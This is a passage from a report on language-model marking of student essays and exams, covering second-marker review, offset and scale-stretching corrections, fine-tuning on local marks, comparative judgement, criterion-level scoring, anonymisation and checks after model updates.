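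Some participants thought people would have more confidence in a "specialised marking tool" than in "AI marking". Changing the name would not make the marks more accurate, and the Greek experiment shows that a label can affect how thoroughly people correct a mark. The groups identified some people's worries, but they had only 25 participants, all discussing psychology courses, which is too few to tell how common those worries are.

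### AI as a second marker

Staff, students and the project's advisory board agreed that AI should never decide the final mark, but they were more open to using it to check human marking. OPRAISE describes one version in which an examiner and an AI mark the same work independently, and a large difference between their marks triggers a review. Williamson also considers quality assurance a promising use, and Ofqual supports work on it.

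This arrangement has a clear advantage over asking a teacher to approve an AI's marks, because the first examiner marks the essay without seeing the machine's mark and being influenced by it. A university could also give every essay a second reading, which it may not be able to afford with human markers alone. The advisory board wanted people to treat a disagreement between the two marks as a reason to look again, not as proof that either was wrong.

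There are also long-term risks. OPRAISE warns that workload and natural biases could lead reviewers to defer to the AI. Universities that cut back on human marking might also struggle to collect good human marks for future checks, or to go back to human marking at all. Williamson similarly lists the loss of marking expertise as a risk.

Compression makes it harder to decide which differences should trigger a review. Suppose a university reviews every essay on which the examiner's and the AI's marks differ by ten or more. With models like those that Corsi and colleagues tested, this would mainly pick out Firsts and work below 50, where the average gap was about 12 marks. Many of those human marks would be sound. But if an examiner gave 66 to an essay worth 60, and the AI gave it 61, the gap would be too small to trigger a review.

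The review could introduce errors if the reviewer sees both marks. When a human marker gives an essay a First and the AI puts it in the low 60s, the human mark looks generous, and a reviewer who assumes the stricter marker is the better one may lower it. One way to avoid this, suggested by Texas's procedure, is to give the reviewer the essay without either mark.

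## Can generous marking be corrected?

A department can remove most of a model's average leniency or severity by comparing its marks with a few dozen human ones and subtracting the average difference. This doesn't undo compression, and it leaves large errors on individual essays. Training models on local marks has fixed more, but the best evidence comes from two coding exams at one university. Asking models to compare essays instead of marking them cancels uniform generosity, though someone still has to decide what mark to give each place in the ranking.

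### Subtracting an offset

An offset is a fixed number of marks that a department subtracts from every mark a model gives. To estimate it, staff and the model mark the same anchor essays, and the department averages the differences between their marks.

| Human mark | Model's mark | Difference | Error after subtracting 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52 | 60 | +8 | +3 |
| 58 | 63 | +5 | 0 |
| 63 | 68 | +5 | 0 |
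| 66 | 69 | +3 | −2 |
| 71 | 75 | +4 | −1 |

The average difference is +5, so a new essay that the model gives 67 would receive 62. The corrected marks have no bias on average, but the weakest anchor still gets three marks too many.

Sunkavalli tested offsets on the Brazilian practice essays, where most of the models were too harsh, so the correction usually raised marks. In each of 200 trials, Sunkavalli calculated the offset from a set of anchor essays and tested it on 400 others. Averaged over the twelve models, the root mean squared error fell from 191 points out of 1,000 to 167 with ten anchors, 162 with 30 and 160 with 100.

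Extra anchors help so little because most of the error isn't in the offset. If the differences between a model's marks and the human marks have a standard deviation of s, an offset estimated from n anchors has a variance of s²/n. The expected squared error on a new essay is then

s² + s²/n = s²(1 + 1/n).

With s at 159.5, this formula gives errors of 167, 162 and 160 points, the same as Sunkavalli's results. Even an unlimited number of anchors would leave an error of 159.5 points. Part of that error comes from mistakes in the human marks, which no correction to the model can remove.

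The offset changed many pass/fail decisions. With a pass mark of 600, 56% of all essays passed under the human mark but failed under Nova Lite, the harshest of the cheap models. An offset calculated from 100 anchors cut this share to 10%. But because it raised every mark, the share of essays that wrongly passed rose from 1% to 16%. About a quarter of the decisions were still wrong, and Sunkavalli concludes that none of the models should make such decisions unassisted.

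A department that plans to use an offset can choose a model more for how well it ranks the work than for its average mark. In *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models*, Claude Opus 5.5 ranked the projects best but marked them 41.2 points too low, so it might be the best choice after correction. However, the offset might not work for higher marks, because adding 41.2 to any mark above 58.8 would take it past 100.

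In a study presented at the ICCS 2026 conference, Kucia and colleagues calculated how many human-marked essays, or anchors, it took to detect a bias. They started with five essays and added five at a time until a 95% confidence interval for the average bias excluded zero. The median was ten for the US school essays and five for each of the two collections by learners of English. The largest number was 1,460, for a version of Llama whose bias was only about −0.05 on a six-point scale, too small to matter much.

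These samples are probably too small for setting an offset. Stopping as soon as an interval excludes zero understates the required sample size, and five essays may be enough to show that a model is harsh but too few to estimate by how much. Kucia and colleagues recommend correcting offsets but did not test how much the correction helps.

Their results show that one offset may not suit every criterion. On one collection of learners' essays, scored from 1 to 5, Llama 3.1 70B's bias with the short prompt was +0.18 for content, −0.24 for organisation and −0.50 for language. Adding 0.19 to every score to correct the average bias of −0.19 would double the leniency on content and leave language 0.31 points too low, so each criterion needs its own offset.

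### Stretching the scale

An offset moves every mark by the same amount, so it can't change the gap between two essays' marks. If a model compresses its marks, scoring strong work too low and weak work too high, an offset reduces the error at one end of the scale and increases it at the other. In the UK psychology study, Corsi and colleagues calculated that Claude Opus 4.6 needed an offset of +3.9 marks. Adding that to all three models' marks would reduce their average error on Firsts from −11.9 to −8.0, but increase it on the weakest work from +11.6 to +15.5.

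Undoing compression means moving marks away from their average until they have the same mean and spread as the human marks:

stretched mark = human mean + f × (machine mark − machine mean)

Here f is the standard deviation of the human marks divided by that of the machine marks. If a model halved every gap between the human marks, an f of 2 would restore them exactly. Real models also misjudge individual essays, and stretching the marks magnifies those errors. At Cambridge, f was 2.11 for the three models' combined marks, so an essay they had overrated by 4 marks compared with similar work would end up 8.4 marks too high. The value of f was 1.91 at Manchester Metropolitan and 1.42 at Nottingham.

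Corsi and colleagues worked out both corrections on a fifth of the assignments and tested them on the rest. The results for Claude were as follows.

| Correction | QWK | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.393 | 7.39 |
| Adding 3.9 marks | 0.459 | 6.71 |
| Stretching to the human mean and spread | 0.491 | 7.58 |

Stretching the marks gave the best QWK, because QWK penalises bunched marks, but it also gave the largest error. A university that chose a correction by QWK alone would end up with marks further from the examiners' than the uncorrected ones. Adding an offset cut GPT-5.4's error by about 0.37 marks but made no reliable difference to that of Gemini 3 Flash, which had the smallest bias.

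Spread and accuracy conflict when a model ranks essays poorly. Suppose the human marks have a standard deviation of σ and a correlation of r with the model's marks. If the model's marks are stretched to have the same mean and standard deviation as the human marks, their mean squared error is 2σ²(1 − r). Giving every essay the cohort's average mark would produce an error of σ², so the stretched marks are less accurate than a uniform mark if r is below 0.5. None of the models reached a rank correlation of 0.5 at Manchester Metropolitan or Nottingham.

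A different straight-line correction minimises the mean squared error, at σ²(1 − r²), but the corrected marks have a standard deviation of only rσ. If σ is 10 and r is 0.5, the typical error is 8.7 marks and the spread is half that of the human marks. Stretching restores the full spread but raises the typical error to 10.

Sunkavalli's results fit these formulas. The human marks for the Brazilian essays had a standard deviation of about 180 points, and the models' average correlation with them was about 0.515. With these values, the formulas give an error of 154 for the most accurate straight line and 177 for marks with the same spread as the human marks. Sunkavalli's straight-line correction had an error of 154. Equipercentile equating, which replaces each machine mark with the human mark at the same percentile, had an error of 178. Sunkavalli attributes the higher error to overfitting,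 but restoring the spread could be enough to explain it.

The better correction depends on how a university will use the marks. Compressed marks are closer to the examiners' on average but include too few Firsts. Stretched marks include about the right number of Firsts, but some go to the wrong students.

### Training on local marks

Training can improve how a model ranks student work, which shifting or stretching its marks cannot do. Habibullah and colleagues trained five small open models on answers from their computer vision and machine-learning exams. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of additional weights and leaves the original model unchanged. Each of the roughly 3,900 training examples paired one student's answer to one question with the average of two graders' marks. The researchers kept back a fifth of the students for testing.

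| | Computer vision exam (35 points) | Machine-learning exam (about 65 points) |
|---|---|---|
| Average error before training | 5.54 | 7.95 |
| After training on the other exam only | 3.57 | 5.36 |
| After training on both exams | 1.87 | 3.41 |
| Average gap between the two graders | 2.83 | 5.19 |

Before training, the five models' average bias ranged from 5.9 points too harsh to 9.5 too generous. After training on both exams, all five were between 0.2 and 0.9 points too generous. Training also made the marks less compressed. On the computer vision exam, the standard deviation of Llama 3.1 8B's marks was 2.1 points before training, while the trained models' standard deviations were 7.3 to 7.5, close to the human figure of 8.0. Harsh instructions had led some untrained models to give almost everyone zero, but they changed the trained models' average error by no more than 0.32 points.

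The gap between the two graders isn't a fair benchmark for a model compared with their average, so Habibullah and colleagues also calculated, for each student,

d = ½(|M − G₁| + |M − G₂|) − |G₁ − G₂|,

where M is the model's mark and G₁ and G₂ are the two graders' marks. A negative average means that the model differed from each grader less than the graders differed from each other. It was reliably negative in nine of the ten combinations of model and exam, and in the tenth the model did about as well as a grader.

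These results may not carry over to other courses. Both exams tested coding at one university, and the training and test sets contained different students' answers to the same questions. The models also learn the graders' standard, so training on lenient marks will make them lenient too. Few departments have thousands of answers marked independently by two people, although training on one exam did improve four of the five models on the other. The exception was a small Gemma model, whose error on the machine-learning exam rose slightly after training on the computer vision exam alone.

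### Comparing essays instead of marking them

In comparative judgement, a judge reads two essays and chooses the better one. After many such choices, a statistical model turns the results into a scale. *Allocate Marginal Reviews to Borderline Papers Using LLM Comparative Ranking* (2026), which applies the method to research papers, uses the Bradley–Terry model:

P(i beats j) = exp(θᵢ) / (exp(θᵢ) + exp(θⱼ))

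Each essay has a score θ, and software finds the scores that best fit the results. Suppose essay A beats essay B in three out of four comparisons, and B beats essay C equally often. The odds are 3 to 1 each time, so A's score is ln 3, or about 1.1, above B's, and B's is the same amount above C's. The model then predicts that A will beat C nine times out of ten.

A judge who is equally generous to every essay cannot raise anyone on this scale. If generosity adds c to every score, the factor exp(c) appears in every term of the formula and cancels out. This also means the scale has no fixed zero, so a school has to attach marks to it. If teachers give A 70 and C 50, then B, which is halfway between them on the scale, gets 60. If they mark generously and give A 75 and C 55, B gets 65, so leniency in these anchor marks would still inflate everyone's marks.

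Shibata and Miyamura (2025), in *LCES*, tested comparisons on ASAP and TOEFL essays without using human marks to set the scale. They had each model make 5,000 comparisons, then trained a small program to predict the results from the essays' text. Comparing every pair among 1,000 essays would have taken 499,500 comparisons. They gave the lowest-scoring essay the bottom mark and the highest-scoring one the top mark. The table shows the average QWK over eight essay tasks in each collection.

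| Model | ASAP, direct marking | ASAP, comparison | TOEFL, direct marking | TOEFL, comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.19 | 0.67 | 0.02 | 0.63 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.43 | 0.63 | 0.12 | 0.66 |
| GPT-4o | 0.51 | 0.65 | 0.24 | 0.65 |

Part of this improvement probably comes from spreading the marks over the whole scale, which raises QWK even if the ranking stays the same. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) supports this explanation. It found that comparing research papers had no advantage after recalibration, so comparison had improved where the scores fell on the scale but not how the papers were ranked.

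The method also gives wrong marks in an ordinary class because it always uses the whole scale. If every essay deserved between 55 and 70 percent, it would still give the worst one 0 and the best one 100. Shibata and Miyamura acknowledge this problem, which human-marked anchors would solve. Their method was also less accurate on ASAP than programs trained on human-marked essays from the same task, which reached a QWK of 0.74 to 0.79.

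Comparing essays does not remove a judge's preference for certain kinds. If a judge favours long or polished essays, those essays win more often and score higher. Eedi's *AI in Education #1* reports that Daisy Christodoulou, director of education at No More Marking, would prefer a model with 80% agreement that ignored length to one with 95% agreement that rewarded it. People would soon find out that the second model rewarded length and write longer essays.

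The order of the two essays can also affect the judgement. When Shibata and Miyamura swapped them, GPT-4o changed 10% of its judgements on ASAP, while Mistral 7B changed 51% on TOEFL. They then had each pair judged in both orders and counted contradictory answers as a tie, which raised average QWK by at most 0.026. *Who can we trust?* (2026) describes a similar problem with judges that give probabilities. The chance that A beats B and the chance that B beats A should add to 1, but they may not if the judge favours one position. Models can also rank A above B, B above C and C above A, which no single scale can represent.

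### Comparative judgement in schools

No More Marking sells comparative judgement to schools and says more than 1,400 use the method worldwide. The company first had language models mark each piece of writing directly, but the models made baffling errors and often disagreed with teachers. According to No More Marking's *AI is uncannily good at judging writing*, it then switched to comparisons and used them to assess about 70,000 pieces of writing by pupils in Years 7 to 9 at 177 UK secondary schools.

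Teachers made 133,983 of the comparisons, and the AI agreed with 83% of their decisions. In *The black box of AI assessment*, Christodoulou and Wheadon, the company's education director and chief executive, put agreement between two people at about 85% for creative writing. Most of the disagreements were about pieces with similar scores. Half involved a gap of 15 points or less on a scale from about 300 to 700, and only 324 involved a gap of more than 80.

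The company attributes all the very large disagreements to human error, such as a teacher pressing the wrong button or struggling with bad handwriting. But it has a commercial interest in this conclusion and reviewed the disagreements itself. The agreement rate also depends on which pieces the judges compare, since almost anyone can tell a very good essay from a very bad one. Research Schools Network's *Why teachers are embracing No More Marking's AI tool* reports 77% agreement in a history trial.

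No More Marking recommends that AI make 90% of the judgements and teachers 10%, so that people still see every piece twice. Christodoulou and Wheadon say they have found no systematic way to fool the AI judges, but they plan further tests. They also say that AI has trouble with unusual responses and that they still need to compare its scores with results from other reading and mathematics tests.

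Consistency alone is weak evidence of accuracy, because a judge who always chose the longer essay would be extremely consistent. RM Compare's *Beyond the Black Box*, published by a company that sells a rival service, summarises a 2026 study by Alzarahni and colleagues in which GPT-4o and human experts compared 90 Arabic essays. GPT-4o's judgements had a reliability of 0.98, against 0.83 for the experts, but its scores correlated with theirs at only 0.67.

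### Scoring each criterion separately

When a model scores several criteria in one reply, its overall judgment of the work can influence every score, which is known as the halo effect. Sunkavalli had six cheap models score 125 Brazilian essays on one competency at a time. The median halo correlation fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and five of the six models improved.

Separate scores can show students more clearly what to work on, but they don't make a model less generous. A lenient model could give five scores that are all too high. Asking for one overall mark instead of five scores also changed how severely the models marked, so a department that changes the format should estimate its offset again.

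The layout of the rubric may also affect scores. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found that models tend to favour score options in particular positions in the list. Repeating the marking with the options in a few random orders reduced the resulting error for most models. Agreement with human marks improved mainly for models that started with a strong position bias.

### Removing identity information

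If a student's name and background are removed, a model can't respond to those details directly. Corsi and colleagues removed both before sending any assignments to the models. Tan and colleagues found that a single sentence about the student changed the feedback, so leaving that sentence out would remove its effect.

In the experiment by Jadhav and colleagues, informal language and non-native phrasing lowered marks although the content was meant to stay the same, so hiding names would not protect a student who writes that way. Rewriting every essay in standard English before marking might reduce the penalty, but it could also improve unclear arguments, and it would make no sense in a course that assesses language.

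Removing all context could make marking harsher for some students. Kucia and colleagues gave their models no information about the writers' age, education or first language, and suggest that the models may have marked everyone against the standard of an ideal native speaker. That could help explain why the models marked grammar so strictly. A teacher can avoid this by giving the model the expected standard for the whole class, for example that the essays come from an intermediate English course, without describing individual students.

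### Checking anchor essays after an update

An offset is valid only for the model version and instructions that produced it. Sunkavalli therefore recommends keeping a fixed set of anchor essays and having each new version mark them. The school subtracts the old mark from the new one for each essay and uses a paired t-test to check whether the average change is larger than chance would produce. This comparison needs no new human marks, but the school must have kept the old version's marks.

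With 20 anchor essays, the test had at least an 86% chance of detecting four of the five version changes in the study. The fifth, a 19-point drop between Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, took about 100 anchors to detect reliably. Score changes on individual essays had a standard deviation of at least 47 points, so the average change across 20 essays has a standard error of at least 10.5. A 19-point drop is less than twice that and could easily be chance.

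If the average has changed, the school needs a new offset. The false decline between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 was 133 points. Giving each model its own offset, based on 100 human-marked anchors, reduced the decline to 0.1 points on average. For a single school, the remaining error would usually be within 13 points either way.

Watching QWK is less useful, because with 20 anchors it had only a 77% chance of detecting the change between the two Sonnet versions. A test of the average can miss a change in compression, because a new version could raise the marks of weak essays and lower those of strong ones by the same amount. Schools should also compare the spread of the marks.

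### Making feedback more critical

Generous feedback is harder to correct than generous marks because subtracting a number can't fix it. Adding criticism helps only if the criticism is right, and models already report some faults that don't exist.

In the most promising test, by Han and colleagues, experts found GPT-3.5's comments more accurate and more critical when it was given the essay's scores. But GPT-3.5 is old, and an accuracy rating doesn't show how many real faults the model missed or how many false ones it added.

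Better-designed praise may leave more room for criticism. *From Crafting Text to Crafting Thought* (2026) describes Writor, a writing tool that links praise to criticism and gives slightly more suggestions than compliments. It might tell a student that the last sentence summarises the paragraph and strengthens the argument, instead of just saying "great job". In an audit, Writor's praise was more specific than praise from a generic prompt. The professionals who tried it rated its balance of praise and criticism higher than any other quality, but neither result shows that its criticisms are correct.

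Prompting alone may not reproduce a teacher's judgement about when to criticise. Almousa and colleagues tried three prompting strategies with six models, and none matched the mix of teacher feedback. From one draft to the next, five types of teacher feedback reliably changed in frequency. The best model's feedback did so for three types, and some models' feedback for none.

To test a fix properly, researchers could plant known faults in some drafts, leave others unaltered, and have experts check every criticism the model makes. A prompt that finds twice as many real faults is no improvement for students if most of its extra comments are wrong. In the Michigan economics trial, teaching assistants could reject a wrong suggestion before the student received it, but they still had to notice any fault the tool missed.
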